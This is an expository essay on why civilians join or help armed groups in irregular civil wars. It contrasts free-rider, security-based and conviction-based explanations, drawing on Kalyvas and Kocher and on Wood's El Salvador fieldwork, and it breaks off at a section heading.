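# Security and conviction as motives for joining sides in civil wars

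## Why joining a side in a civil war needs explaining

A civil war is a war inside one state, usually between its government and an armed group that wants to overthrow it, change its policies or break away from the state. Both sides force some people to serve, but many others risk their lives by choosing to join, or to help without joining. Political scientists and economists have disagreed for half a century about why. Some think people take sides mainly because it looks safer than staying out. Others point to moral outrage and pride. Still others start with the armed groups, because a group that can pay recruits may attract different people from one that can offer only a cause.

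Most of this debate concerns irregular war, in which there are no fixed front lines and the rebels live and hide among civilians. In a conventional civil war, like Spain's in 1936–39, two armies fight across a front, so civilians can at least see where the danger lies. Bueno de Mesquita (2017), in *Rebel tactics*, cites a count by Stathis Kalyvas and Laia Balcells showing that since the Second World War, rebels have relied on conventional fighting in about one-third of civil wars and on irregular tactics in about two-thirds. Kalyvas (2006), in *The Logic of Violence in Civil War*, divides the patchwork of territory in an irregular war into areas the government controls day and night, areas the rebels control just as firmly, and a contested zone in between, where soldiers may hold a village in name while guerrillas come in after dark to raid and punish.

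Rebels in such a war survive because their enemies cannot find them. The CIA estimated that of nearly two million small-unit operations in Vietnam from 1966 to 1968, fewer than 1 percent made contact with the insurgents. But the rebels' neighbours often know who they are, and any of them could inform on them. Kalyvas quotes a member of the Irish Republican Army as saying, "Without the community we were irrelevant."

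### Helping, joining and believing

A person's part in an irregular war can therefore begin with keeping quiet. Collaboration goes further. It is help from a civilian who does not become a member of the armed group, such as a meal, a bed for the night, or word that soldiers are on the road. Joining means becoming a member, as a fighter or in some other regular role. In practice, people move gradually from collaborating to joining. Kalyvas retells the story of a Nicaraguan peasant who wanted no part in the war between the Sandinista government and the contra rebels. He met some contras by chance in a forest and gave them food. After that he found it hard to return to being neutral, and he became their courier. By 1983, under pressure from both state security and the contras, he was a full combatant, though he had never made a specific decision to collaborate.

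Stories like this are why Kalyvas distinguishes between support as an attitude (which side a person would like to win) and support as behaviour (what the person does for a side). In peacetime each is a fair guide to the other, but in an irregular war they diverge because armed men are watching. Kalyvas takes an example from Stuart Herrington's account of Vietnam, in which a rice farmer plays the outraged peasant at a midnight Communist rally, then votes in a government election the next day while the hamlet chief watches. The Viet Cong could then report that 90 percent of the villagers backed the revolution, and the village chief could report that more than 95 percent had voted, nearly all of them for anti-Communists. Both reports would be accurate about behaviour, but no one could learn from them what the farmer wanted.

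The same act can also fit several motives, so counting collaborators cannot establish why they collaborated. A household that gives rice to guerrillas may believe in their programme, have a cousin in the band, or fear what would happen if it refused. Kalyvas lists several reasons for joining or helping a side, including family ties, revenge, status, pay, boredom with ordinary life, protection from the other side, and anger at a public humiliation, and he thinks most people act on a mixture. One historian used wartime records to estimate that as many as 80 percent of French Waffen-SS volunteers in Marseille had mixed motives. Observers who favour the rebels tend to explain help to the rebels by belief and help to the government by fear, and those who favour the government tend to do the reverse.

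### The free-rider problem

*The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), by the economist Mancur Olson, challenges the assumption that if enough people suffer under a regime, they will rise against it. That assumption underlies the obvious explanation of rebellion, which is grievance, a felt injustice such as poverty, exclusion or abuse that people blame on others. Olson wrote mostly about trade unions and lobbies, but his reasoning applies to any large group with a common aim.

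A public good is a benefit that nobody can feasibly withhold from one member of a group once the others have it. When a hated regime falls, for example, people who hid benefit along with those who fought. But each contributor gives up his own time or money, or his life, and in a large group one person's contribution is too small to make a noticeable difference to the result. Someone who cares only about his own welfare will therefore let others do the work, even if he badly wants the result. Everyone else can reason the same way, and then the work does not get done. This free-rider problem can arise even when nobody is apathetic or mistaken about his interests. Critics of Marx took the absence of workers' revolutions as proof that people are less calculating than Marx supposed. Olson replied that it could just as well result from calculation, since a worker who expected to gain from a proletarian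 government would still have no reason to risk his life for one.

Olson saw two ways a group could still obtain a common good. In a small group, one member may gain so much from the good that he will provide it alone. A large group needs coercion or what Olson called a selective incentive, which is a reward only for those who take part or a penalty only for those who do not. He pointed to taxes as evidence. No major modern state has supported itself on voluntary contributions, even though patriotism is about as strong a shared feeling as modern politics can offer.

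*The paradox of revolution* (Tullock, 1971) applied this reasoning to revolt. *Revolutions and rational choice* (Courtois, Nessah and Tazdaït, 2024) gives a simplified version of Tullock's model with three possible situations: the rebels are strong enough to win whatever one person does, they are so weak that they lose whatever he does, or the two sides are so evenly matched that his taking part tips the balance.

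Suppose a villager values a rebel victory at 1,000 points. Joining the rebels carries an expected loss of 50 points from the risk of wounds, prison or death. These numbers and the probabilities in the table are invented for illustration.

| Situation | Probability | If he joins | If he stays home |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rebels win with or without him | 40% | 950 | 1,000 |
| He tips the balance | 0.1% | 950 | 0 |
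| Rebels lose with or without him | 59.9% | −50 | 0 |
| Average, weighted by probability | | 351 | 400 |

He does better at home, by 49 points. The 40 percent chance that the rebels win anyway plays no part in the choice, because he enjoys that victory either way. What counts is the chance that he personally makes the difference, multiplied by the value of victory, and that comes to 1 point against a cost of 50. (One chance in a thousand is generous for a single recruit in a national war.)

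Making a potential recruit angrier at the government does little to change his decision. If he values victory at 2,000 points instead of 1,000, the advantage of staying home shrinks only from 49 points to 48, and he would have to value victory at more than 50,000 before joining became the better choice. This is Tullock's most direct challenge to explanations based on grievance. Apolte's *Gordon Tullock's Theory of Revolution and Dictatorship* reworks the model and finds that Tullock overlooked revolutions that grow by accident out of individual acts involving little effort or risk. It still upholds his conclusion that how badly a population suffers does not consistently predict whether an uprising will succeed. Selective incentives have a larger effect in Tullock's model. A 60-point reward that goes only to members makes joining the better choice, and so does a 60-point punishment for those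 who stay home.

This roughly describes what most people do. Wood (2003), in *Insurgent Collective Action and Civil War in El Salvador*, estimates that about two-thirds of the peasants in the areas she studied gave the insurgents no active support. But it doesn't explain the remaining third, or all the revolutions that did gain a mass following.

Samuel Popkin took up that problem in *The Rational Peasant* (1979), a study of Vietnam under French rule. He argued that successful movements recruited members with selective incentives. As Courtois and colleagues summarise the book, the Catholic Church, two local religious movements and the Communist-led Viet Minh all won peasants over by representing them in court against landlords, easing their dealings with officials and getting their rents reduced, but only if they joined. Popkin supported his argument by comparing two famines in central Vietnam.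 During the famine of 1930–31, peasants in Nghệ An and Hà Tĩnh provinces rose against the French, and historians had often blamed the famine for the revolt. A worse famine in the same area at the turn of the century had killed thirty thousand people without widespread protest. By 1930, however, more than three hundred Communist organisers were at work there. In a passage that Cochrane reproduces in *Thought Provokers*, Popkin wrote that what mattered was "the risk to individual participants", not the threat to a class.

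The comparison is good evidence that misery alone does not produce revolt, but weaker evidence for the role of incentives, since organisers also bring news, coordination and a doctrine, and Popkin himself stressed the first two. Lichbach (1994), in *What Makes Rational Peasants Revolutionary?*, later found selective incentives in every kind of peasant struggle he examined, from everyday foot-dragging to organised rebellion, but concluded that without ideology they can harm the cause they are meant to serve. Maranto and Tuchman (1992) applied a Tullock-style model to the Vietnamese wars of 1945–75 and concluded that peasants cared mainly about their physical security and about which side would win.

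It is also unclear what should count as an incentive. Tullock included the entertainment value of taking part, though he doubted that people would run severe risks for fun. In 1974, Morris Silver replaced entertainment with a "psychic income" that included a sense of duty to class, country or God. Olson had warned against relying on moral incentives because researchers can hardly measure them. His warning was sound, because if a feeling of duty counts as a private benefit, then every rebel can be said to have joined for private benefit, and no evidence could count against the theory.

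### Founders and later joiners

Popkin's answer assumes that somebody already has rewards to hand out. The Viet Minh could win rent reductions for its members because it already had cadres and a reputation. The people who found a rebel organisation face the free-rider problem in its worst form, since they bear the heaviest burdens and have nobody to compensate them. Courtois and colleagues call this the first-mover paradox. One reply is that founders expect prestige and power later. That fits some founders, but it fits Lenin less well. In January 1917 he told an audience of young workers in Zurich that his generation might not live to see the decisive battles of the coming revolution. A speech is weak evidence of a man's motives, but this one counts somewhat against the idea that founders act because they expect to benefit later.

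The philosopher Jon Elster called such people "everyday Kantians", after Kant's rule that one should act as one would want everyone to act. They do what they think is right whether or not others follow. Kalyvas and Kocher (2007), in *How "Free" Is Free Riding in Civil Wars?*, do not examine them further. In their view, the world has plenty of would-be Che Guevaras, most of whom fail, and it is followers who turn a conspiracy into a war. They quote the economist Paul Collier's contrast between the Michigan Militia, which never grew beyond a handful of part-time volunteers, and the FARC in Colombia, which grew to about 12,000 people. Leaders and followers also often come from different backgrounds. In El Salvador, Wood reports, about a dozen urban intellectuals led the FMLN guerrilla alliance, while the great majority of its fighters were poor and rural. Research on motives deals mostly with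 followers, so its findings may not hold for leaders.

### Two premises

The free-rider argument, as Kalyvas and Kocher set it out, rests on the premises that everyone shares the benefits of victory, including people who did nothing to bring it about, and that taking part is riskier than staying out. In ordinary politics the risk is small, and an activist can get a casual acquaintance to sign a petition. Getting the same acquaintance to risk prison or death is much harder, especially when the benefits of victory are remote. By 1999 the typical civil war had lasted sixteen years, and the government won a great many such wars.

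Each of the main accounts of joining changes a different part of this picture. In his resource account, Jeremy Weinstein keeps the free-rider problem and asks what a given group has to offer, arguing that money and shared beliefs attract different kinds of recruit. Wood's conviction account adds a motive missing from the villager's calculation, the moral and emotional worth of acting, which does not depend on winning and which a person cannot get by staying home. Kalyvas and Kocher defend the security account, which disputes the premise about risk. In the table, the villager who stays home loses nothing when the rebels are defeated, but that zero is an assumption. If soldiers burn villages regardless of who lives in them, the villager can lose by staying home too. If that loss is 50 points, the same as for joining, then joining comes out ahead by 1.

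## The security account: people join to stay alive

Soldiers and historians have often remarked that brutal campaigns against guerrillas seem to produce more guerrillas. Two earlier works use this observation to explain why people join. Mason and Krane's *The Political Economy of Death Squads* (1989) argues that peasants normally avoid risk, and become revolutionary soldiers only when there is both a rebel organisation and a high level of indiscriminate violence, meaning violence whose victims are chosen by place or group rather than by what they did. The sociologist Jeff Goodwin's *No Other Way Out* (2001) likewise treats indiscriminate state violence as a central cause of rebel recruitment.

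Kalyvas and Kocher draw on both, but they point out that research on repression and revolt still assumed joining was the dangerous choice, and that hardly anyone had compared the danger with that of staying at home. They criticise Wood's book on El Salvador for the same reason. It calls taking part risky and cites evidence that poor farmers made up a very large share of the people the state killed. That evidence shows that being a poor farmer was dangerous, but not whether farmers who joined the insurgency died more often than neighbours who kept out of it.

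### Two risks of death

Kalyvas and Kocher make their argument in words, but it fits on one line. Let *r* be a villager's chance of dying in the war if he joins the rebels, and *s* his chance of dying if he stays out. *L* is how much he would lose by dying. *M* is everything else that joining offers him, such as pay, revenge, belief in the cause, or the slight chance that he personally decides the war. He does better to join when

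*M* > (*r* − *s*) × *L*

The free-rider argument in effect sets *s* at zero. The villager in the earlier example gained 1 point from the chance of deciding the outcome and lost 50 from the danger of joining. Suppose the whole 50 comes from a 5 percent chance of death, and death counts as a loss of 1,000 points. The table keeps his risk inside the group fixed and raises his risk outside it. All the numbers are again invented.

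| Risk of death if he joins | Risk of death if he stays out | Advantage of joining, in points |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0% | −49 |
| 5% | 3% | −19 |
| 5% | 5% | +1 |
| 5% | 7% | +21 |

In the first row, recruiters would have to offer 49 points' worth of pay or persuasion for him to break even. In the second row, they would need only 19. In the third row, the two risks cancel, and the single point is enough for him to join. Kalyvas and Kocher therefore think grievance becomes a serious explanation again when the risks are equal, since a modest reason to join is enough if joining adds no danger.

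In the last row, he would join even if he did not care who won, or even if he disliked the side by less than 20 points. The puzzle is then why the whole village hasn't joined, which is the reverse of Olson's and Tullock's.

### Why staying out can be deadlier

A person can usually make himself safer in a riot by going home, but this doesn't work in an irregular war, where the army's enemies live in the same villages as everyone else and are hard to tell apart from civilians. Kalyvas (2006) calls this the identification problem in *A Theory of Irregular War I*, a chapter of *The Logic of Violence in Civil War*. A Pakistani officer who fought in Bangladesh in 1971 complained that a rebel with a gun under his arm could drop it in a field and start work as an innocent farmer.

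An army that cannot tell who is a rebel may judge people by visible traits, such as their village, ethnicity, sex or age. In March 1944 the German authorities in Greece announced that they would answer sabotage by hanging three residents of the nearest village, unless someone caught the saboteurs within 48 hours or the villagers could show that they had actively discouraged the attack. The aim was to frighten people into informing. But troops usually left after such operations, and anyone who had helped them then faced the guerrillas alone. In Bangladesh, a volunteer who guided an army column to a rebel hideout came home to find his three sons dead and his daughter kidnapped.

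Under these conditions, obeying the army does not keep people safe. A German report from the occupied Soviet Union described how the average inhabitant reasoned. If he stayed with the Germans, the Bolsheviks would shoot him when they came back, and if they never came back, the Germans would shoot him sooner or later. He therefore concluded, "If I join the partisans, I shall probably save myself."

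Some armies try to target particular people for what they have done. To do this they need informers, and informers have private grudges. A US adviser in Vietnam recalled a man who freed his family of three generations of debt by reporting the creditors as Viet Cong. Officers and rebels have too little time to check such reports, and both tend to kill when in doubt. Some Vietnamese insurgents had the slogan "Better to kill mistakenly than release mistakenly."

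Real rebels are hard to catch. Kalyvas and Kocher describe how a rebel organisation warns its members of raids, gives them safe houses, bunkers, escape routes and stores of food, and trains them to hide. In some very poor countries the fighters may be the only people able to avoid famine. Because rebels are better hidden, even an army that starts with a list of both rebels and innocents is more likely to find the innocents.

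Jan Gross's history of Poland under German occupation, on which Kalyvas draws, shows how much safer members of the resistance could be than other people. They carried better forged papers and had rehearsed answers to the usual police questions. If the police arrested one of them, the network tried to get him out or gave his family money for bribes. People outside the network took fewer precautions, often fatally, because they assumed the Germans would establish their innocence and release them after a few days. A Greek villager remembered a night raid in which the Germans caught only men who had nothing to do with the partisans, because the men who did were sleeping outside the village. In another Greek town, the active Communists got away, but a former Communist ignored a warning to run because he had broken with the party, and the Germans executed him.

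Kalyvas and Kocher's starkest example is the massacre at El Mozote, El Salvador, where an army battalion killed hundreds of people in 1981. About 70 percent of the village's pre-war population had already left, including several dozen who had joined the guerrillas or supported the government. The anthropologist Leigh Binford found that the victims, who had stayed and supported neither side, were the least politically committed of the inhabitants.

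El Mozote is good evidence that staying out of a civil war can be deadly, but weaker evidence that joining a side was the way to survive, because most of the people who escaped seem to have just left. Kalyvas and Kocher reply that people who flee also face losses and danger. Farmers lose their land and their living, and soldiers may shoot men of fighting age as they run, which is one reason refugee camps hold mostly women, children and the old.

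### Reprisals and recruits in occupied Europe

The security account must show both that bystanders were in danger and that the danger led them to join. For the second claim, Kalyvas and Kocher rely mainly on histories of the Second World War. In Greece, according to one study they quote, the Germans burned villages and left many of the men with almost nowhere to go except the guerrilla bands. In Yugoslavia, German observers concluded that reprisals were driving peaceful and politically indifferent Serbs to the partisans. In France, the maquis, the rural bands of the Resistance, grew quickly only after the Germans began drafting Frenchmen to work in German factories. Many who went into hiding to avoid the draft had not considered resistance before.

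The timing in France is the most persuasive part of this account. Frenchmen had reason to hate the occupation before the labour draft, but the draft changed what would happen to a young man who did nothing. The Greek case is more ambiguous because the reprisals gave survivors a reason to join besides safety. According to the same study, the killing of women, children and old men fed hatred and a desire for vengeance.

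Other French evidence separates the motives better. Young men who wanted to avoid the labour draft tended to join the maquis if they lived in the countryside, but in the cities they were more likely to join the Milice, the militia that hunted the Resistance. Kalyvas cites the historian Paul Jankowski, who found that between a quarter and a third of Milice members had signed up to escape the draft, some of them on the day their summons arrived. Only about 5 percent had joined out of conviction. One said he preferred the Milice to an unknown maquis because he could stay near his family and his job. The figures come from judicial records, and men accused of collaboration had reason to play down their beliefs. Still, if the same threat sent similar men to opposite sides depending on where they lived, belief cannot have determined which side most of them joined.

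### Rebels must be able to protect people

State violence helps the rebels only if joining them is safer than staying at home. Kalyvas and Kocher stress that mass killing by the state does not make an insurgency grow on its own, because the rebels must also be able and willing to protect people. Where they are too weak, civilians flee, as they did in Darfur, or go over to the government, as many did in Guatemala, Peru and Chechnya. Kalyvas (2012) keeps this condition when he restates his theory in *Micro-Level Studies of Violence in Civil War*, arguing that indiscriminate violence leads civilians to seek the rival group's protection only if that protection is available.

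Protection usually means helping people escape or shelter from attack, and seldom means beating the army in battle. Under Japanese occupation, Chinese Communists drilled whole villages in running for shelter together, which made peasants safer than they could have been separately. In Vietnam, villagers dug tunnels. Such methods have limits. A Viet Cong organiser in South Vietnam reported that his movement was strongest in villages the government had not shelled and weak where shelling was frequent. David Elliott, the historian who recorded the remark, concluded that a little shelling helped the Viet Cong but a lot hurt them. Kalyvas suggests that under heavy fire they could no longer protect anyone.

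Civilians may also blame the rebels for provoking the army into attacking them. After the maquis briefly held the French town of Saint-Amand, a resident said that they had left the town to suffer the consequences of their actions. In Argentina, left-wing groups set out to provoke the army, expecting its brutality to start a revolution. The army responded as brutally as they expected, but it destroyed them, and the public had no one else to turn to.

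The condition also explains why some people fight for what looks like the wrong side. Chechens have served in pro-Russian militias, Kurds in the Turkish army, and indigenous Guatemalans in militias run by a government that was massacring indigenous villagers. Kalyvas and Kocher argue that if joining any armed group improves the odds of survival, a person may do best to join whichever group can protect him, even one he fears. The anthropologist David Stoll found that many of the Guatemalan militiamen had survived army massacres. Patrolling for the army was a way to keep the guerrillas out of the village and so avoid another massacre.

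Money and revenge can also explain such cases. Turkey paid its Kurdish village guards about $115 a month, a valuable sum there, and other militiamen wanted revenge on rebels who had killed their relatives. But one village guard told a reporter that he had had no choice, and that the houses of men who refused had been burned.

### Protection for members only

Victory is a public good, but rebels can limit protection to the people they choose, for example by offering them a seat in a bunker or a warning of tomorrow's raid. Kalyvas and Kocher call protection a club good, a benefit that members of a group share and can deny to outsiders. This makes it a selective incentive to join. Most of its value comes from the army's actions, because protection is worth more when soldiers kill more indiscriminately.

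Rebels have deliberately used government violence to control or recruit civilians. To punish people who evaded its taxes, the Viet Cong made them stay in hamlets that the government was shelling. Some groups also welcome or provoke reprisals. In April 1944, people in the Greek village of Malandreni learned that partisans planned to ambush a visiting German officer. The local Communist Party secretary asked his regional superior to call off the ambush. The superior answered that the Germans had burned many other villages, and that those villages had joined the partisans.

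An armed group that protects its members attracts people who want the protection and little else. Kalyvas and Kocher open their article with Primo Levi's memory of trying to start a partisan band in the Italian mountains in 1943. The band lacked arms, money and capable men, and outcasts from the plain overwhelmed it, some of them looking only for a hiding place, a fire or a pair of shoes. Such a group has to turn people away because it cannot feed and arm them and because some will not do their share. The historian William McNeill, who served in Greece as a young American envoy, thought a shortage of weapons was the main limit on the size of the Greek partisan army. Recruits were easy to find, since a partisan lived better than a peasant and could also think of himself as a hero.

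This is how Kalyvas and Kocher explain why not everyone joins. The explanation is plausible, but it makes the theory harder to test by counting fighters. A small rebel army might mean that few people wanted to join, or that many did and the rebels refused them. A better test is to compare deaths among fighters with deaths among civilians. Kalyvas and Kocher can do that for the Argolid, a region of Greece. Their records from the Phoenix Program, a campaign against suspected Viet Cong agents, give only indirect evidence about the two risks.

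### Why people help whoever holds the village

Most civilians never face the choice of becoming fighters. They decide whether to give food or information, and to whom, and the risks of each choice depend mostly on who controls the village. Kalyvas gives two main reasons. An armed group that is present day and night can find out who has been helping its enemy and punish them. It can also keep the enemy out, so people who help the group need not fear reprisals at night.

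In the 1970s, when Nicaragua's Sandinistas were guerrillas, many mountain districts supported them. In the 1980s the Sandinistas were the government and held the towns, and many of the same districts supported the contras. This is close to an experiment, but mountain people may simply have resented whoever ruled from the towns. Refugees in Vietnam are a better test because their behaviour went against their opinions. When the government and its American allies forced peasants out of their villages and into camps, many grew more sympathetic to the Viet Cong, but most of them cooperated with the government while in the camps.

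Joining seems to follow a similar pattern. In one region of northern Greece, a village's Communist vote in 1936 poorly predicted how many of its men later joined the Communist-led resistance. The village's distance from the main base of the occupation-era government's forces predicted this almost perfectly, and pre-war politics explained only some of the differences between villages equally far from the base. This finding could also be consistent with conviction as a motive, since distance from the base made it easier for believers to act on their beliefs.

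Kalyvas expects survival to displace other motives the longer a war lasts. In the Mekong Delta, wealthier peasants fled and the Viet Cong gave their land to the poor. But the insecurity that drove the owners away also made the land dangerous to farm, and people came to care less about land than about surviving from day to day. The Viet Cong recruited mainly by persuasion between 1957 and 1962, but later it often relied on conscription.

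Research since 2006 has found that people sometimes help a side that does not control their area. Rex Douglass, whose work Kalyvas reviews, found that the South Vietnamese government obtained information even from contested and rebel-held areas, where fear of the rebels should have kept people quiet. Communities that gave more information suffered less indiscriminate violence. An army with enough firepower can apparently make informing the safer choice even in places it does not hold. This weakens the claim that people help whichever side controls their area, but it fits the broader claim that they act to stay safe.

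### How far the argument goes

Kalyvas and Kocher make a more limited claim than the strongest version of the security account. They apply it only to irregular war, because civilians under aerial bombardment in a conventional war may be in as much danger but usually cannot make themselves safer by changing sides. They also exclude the founders of armed groups from the argument. They do not predict how many people will join, or claim that violence always makes joining and staying out equally risky. They expect the balance of risks to vary between wars, and between districts and months of the same war. They cannot tell from their evidence whether the risks are equal, which would leave the choice to grievance or some other motive, or whether staying out is deadlier.

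If people join to stay alive, recruitment should be easy where the state is absent, because nobody punishes rebels and the rebels can punish those who refuse to join. It may also be easy where the state kills on a large scale, if the rebels survive and want more members. Between these extremes, a government should reduce recruitment if people believe it is hitting the right targets, because joining then becomes riskier relative to staying out. The early evidence was mixed. Jason Lyall found signs that indiscriminate violence had been effective against rebels in Chechnya, while Quy-Toan Do and Lakshmi Iyer concluded the opposite for Nepal.

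Kalyvas is even more cautious about motives. He calls the claim that indiscriminate violence backfires a conjecture, because nobody knows how many people would have joined without the violence. He also thinks the search for one overriding motive is probably misguided. In his view, a small minority is strongly committed, while most people have weak preferences that they set aside when their lives are at stake. They act on the danger they perceive, and violence can distort that perception, so a villager may join the rebels to stay alive even though joining puts him in more danger.

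## The conviction account: El Salvador's insurgent peasants

In rural El Salvador, Wood met many people who had held to their political preferences even when their lives were in danger. They had carried food and information to guerrillas while soldiers and death squads were killing people merely suspected of doing so, and they would have gained most of the same benefits without helping. She concluded that they acted largely from conviction.

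Wood's evidence is mostly about collaboration. She explains in her chapter in *Passionate Politics* (2001) that she concentrated on civilians who helped the guerrillas or belonged to peasant organisations allied with them, and left out full-time fighters.

### The war and the fieldwork

Big landowners and army officers had long run El Salvador together. In the 1970s a broad movement for land reform and political rights challenged them, and the security forces responded with violence. Wood's *Chronology of El Salvador's Civil War* (2003) records that the largest demonstration in the country's history, in January 1980, ended with 20 people dead and 200 wounded. An assassin killed Archbishop Óscar Romero that March, and in November several small guerrilla groups formed the FMLN. The war lasted until the peace agreement of January 1992.

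El Salvador's civil war killed more than 75,000 people in a country of five million, or about one Salvadoran in 56. The American Civil War killed almost the same share of Americans. Seligson and McElhinny, who compared more than twenty sources, put the Salvadoran total higher, at between 80,000 and 94,000, of whom 50,000 to 60,000 were civilians. A UN-sponsored Truth Commission blamed the state's agents, or people under their direction, for more than 85 percent of the serious acts of violence it analysed. In 1981 alone, the human rights office of the San Salvador archdiocese recorded 12,501 political murders. About three in four of the victims whose occupation it knew were *campesinos*, a word that covers landless labourers as well as small farmers.

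The killing was worst from about 1979 to 1983. It then declined, partly because the United States made its aid to the government depend on the government's human rights record. Activists continued to die throughout the war, and leaders of land occupations were especially exposed. A young woman from the hamlet of La Peña, whose brother disappeared in 1982, told Wood that two or three bodies had lain at the road junction every day. (Wood notes that other sources suggest a lower count.)

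Wood spent 26 months on field research, beginning in 1987. She chose five areas that she could reach in a small truck, and where only one or two of the FMLN's five factions were active (Wood 2006, *The Ethical Challenges of Field Research in Conflict Zones*). They differed in how people had farmed before the war and in how many had supported the rebels. Neither army fully controlled any of them. One was Tenancingo, a town that the air force had bombed and its people had abandoned. The two sides agreed to let it be rebuilt, and fifty families returned in January 1986. The other four were in Usulután, a department in the south-east with large estates along its coastal plain.

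She interviewed more than 200 civilians, many repeatedly over several years. She also interviewed eight guerrilla commanders, about a dozen landlords, and army officers and officials. Local priests and nuns introduced her to people who supported neither side and would have been hard to find otherwise. She took notes in nearly illegible longhand because she had to carry them through military checkpoints.

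In 1992 she also asked members of a dozen farming cooperatives in Usulután to draw their land as it had been before the war and as it was that year. Each pair of maps took two days, for which the members were not paid. Few of them had ever seen a map, and one old man who could not read traced the boundaries with his finger while his grandson followed with a marker pen. On the first map of La Normandía, an estate of 1,500 hectares, they drew cotton fields, cattle, an airstrip and a National Guard barracks. On the second, the barracks was gone and about 175 cooperative members were growing corn, sesame and chile on their own plots.

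### The Hacienda California

The Palomo family owned the Hacienda California, next to La Normandía. Before the war it employed almost everyone in the town of Tierra Blanca. Its cotton fields, pastures and salt flats ran ten kilometres south to the sea. Each morning the workers walked to them through a guarded gate, past a bunker with gun ports.

In 1979 the estate's workers went on strike for higher wages. The National Guard troops who lived on the estate responded with growing violence, and the bodies of activists and their relatives began to appear overnight along the coastal highway. Many people fled. A few joined the guerrillas, and many more began helping them in secret. The Palomos, who owned the estate, moved to the capital. They kept the estate out of the 1980 land reform because they had already divided it on paper into nine properties owned by different relatives.

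In 1983 people from the town began planting corn and beans on the empty land, at first without permission. After the government strengthened its hold on Tierra Blanca, the Palomo family's agents reappeared occasionally and the farmers paid rent. In 1987 a few dozen of them formed a cooperative to make their tenancy more secure. Three years later its members elected militant leaders, who affiliated it with a national organisation close to the FMLN. One member told Wood that they had thought it unjust for the Palomos to keep collecting rent after so many people had died.

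On 5 May 1991 the cooperative took over the estate. The Palomos leased it to Francisco Guirola, a powerful commercial farmer, but members blocked the entrance when he arrived. He came back two days later with the National Guard, and members blocked the entrance again in front of journalists the national organisation had called in. A few months later the members took the salt flats too. That September, the government and the FMLN signed an interim agreement, and the members began fencing the estate's boundaries. At the end of January 1992, after the final peace agreement but before the formal ceasefire, the authorities arrested the cooperative's president and vice president. Local FMLN commanders stopped moving their fighters into the ceasefire zones until the two men were free. Under the peace agreement, the cooperative eventually got title to part of the land.

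### Four explanations Wood rejects

Wood accepts that, nationally, this was a class war. Hardly any owners of coffee estates or export firms supported the rebels. She also sees some value in the sociologist Jeffrey Paige's theory that agrarian revolutions occur where landlords get their income from land, and so can concede little, while their workers depend on wages. But class does not explain which of the rural poor took part. In the five areas she studied, both the insurgents and the peasants who joined government patrols or informed for the army came from many kinds of poor rural household.

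The selective incentives that Popkin found in Vietnam were mostly missing in El Salvador. Before the war, organising brought peasants violence and few gains. In the war's early years, the guerrillas had little to offer civilians. By about 1984 they had driven many landlords away, and the abandoned land was valuable, but anyone who stayed in the area could farm it. Residents had to keep quiet about what the guerrillas were doing. They also had to give some tortillas and water to passing guerrillas, as they did to passing soldiers. Apart from a short period in 1986, the rebels did not force people to do more.

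Wood's (2003) most important evidence is that peasants could gain land without joining the insurgency, because the desire for land is the obvious explanation for a peasant revolt. In *Campesino Accounts of Insurgent Participation*, a chapter of her book, she agrees that the insurgency "was about land". But a peasant who wanted land could let others fight the landlords and then plant on the land the landlords left behind, and the inactive two-thirds did something like this. She makes the same argument against scholars who believe that guerrillas win support by governing well. The FMLN provided a few public services in some places, but people could use them without helping it.

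Wood found that some people fled with guerrilla units for protection when the army advanced in the early years of the war. Some of them became supporters, but many others went home once things were calmer, or took refuge in the cities and did nothing more for the rebels. For most of the war the FMLN could offer little protection in the areas Wood studied, and it could not shield civilians from bombing even in its northern strongholds.

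This weakens the security account but does not refute it. Wood's evidence mainly concerns the kind of protection an army provides, not the warnings and hiding places that Kalyvas and Kocher stress. She also did not compare the risks of taking part with those of staying out.

Finally, some theories trace revolts to close-knit villages, where people can shame or punish neighbours who do not do their share. El Salvador had few such villages left. Coffee planters had been displacing indigenous communities since the late nineteenth century, and the massacre of tens of thousands of people after an uprising in 1932 all but destroyed indigenous culture. Cotton and sugar estates then replaced older ties between landlords and tenants with harshly policed wage labour, and families with little land travelled far to find work. In 1973 the Jesuit sociologist Segundo Montes surveyed the rural poor and found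 them resigned to misery and reverent towards civil and military authority. Wood concludes that the sense of community that later sustained the cooperatives must have developed during the conflict.

### Why they took part

In *Insurgent motivations in El Salvador, 1987-96*, Milan reproduces a passage from Wood's methods chapter about people who joined the protests of the 1970s because they had become convinced that "social justice was God's will". They had learned this from liberation theology, a movement in the Catholic Church which taught that God wants justice for the poor in this life as well as the next. For them, taking part was a duty and had value in itself. The belief also overturned the resignation that Montes had observed, which the traditional veneration of saints had tended to reinforce. It was still held at the end of the war. In 1992 a cooperative member told Wood that God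 had made the land for everyone, and that even the rich man had a right to some, provided his plot was no bigger than anyone else's.

When the security forces began killing protesters, some people gave up and others began helping the guerrillas. Wood explains this help as defiance, a way to express outrage at the killings and at earlier humiliations, and perhaps to take revenge. It was mostly secret, and people did it individually. One activist said that as a farm labourer he had sometimes cried with resentment when he could not finish the day's task. Some told Wood that doing nothing about such violence would have made them less than human.

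Defiance avoids the free-rider problem, because a person who refuses to submit has done so even if the rebels lose, and nobody else can do it for him. Defiance therefore works as a selective incentive that no organisation has to provide.

Wood's most original idea is the pleasure in agency, the pride people take in acting together to change their own situation. When she asked one man how life had changed, he acted out how he used to meet the landlord, with his hands together and his head bowed. Then he threw his shoulders back and beat the air with his fist. A cooperative leader told her, "We are capable of managing these properties," which landlords had always denied. People who drew maps for her thanked her for a reminder of their work, and many signed their names after discussing whether it was safe.

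A man can defy the army alone and without success, but he can take pride in running a former estate only if he helped take it and the cooperative has managed to keep it. Wood expects this pleasure to be strong among people whose superiors have long told them that they are incapable, but she does not expect it to matter everywhere. Middle-class environmentalists, for example, may enjoy marching together, but they already take it for granted that they can act on the world.

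The motives therefore mattered at different times. Religious conviction mattered first, during the protests of the 1970s, and defiance mattered most during the terror. After 1983 the killing declined, and neither army could drive the other out of the contested areas. Peasants began to found cooperatives and occupy land openly, and as they succeeded, pride spread and drew in people who had not taken part earlier. This sequence fits poorly with theories that people protest when the state gives them an opening, because some Salvadorans became more deeply involved as those openings were closing.

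Wood exempts the war's last months from her argument. Once it was clear that a peace agreement would give land to the peasants occupying it, material gain was reason enough to occupy, and participation rose quickly. This makes the Hacienda California a less clear example than it first appears. The cooperative took the estate in May 1991, when peace talks were already well advanced and its members could hope to stop paying rent. The member who complained that the Palomos' rent was unjust also had a financial reason to want it ended.

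### How a few defiant people can become a movement

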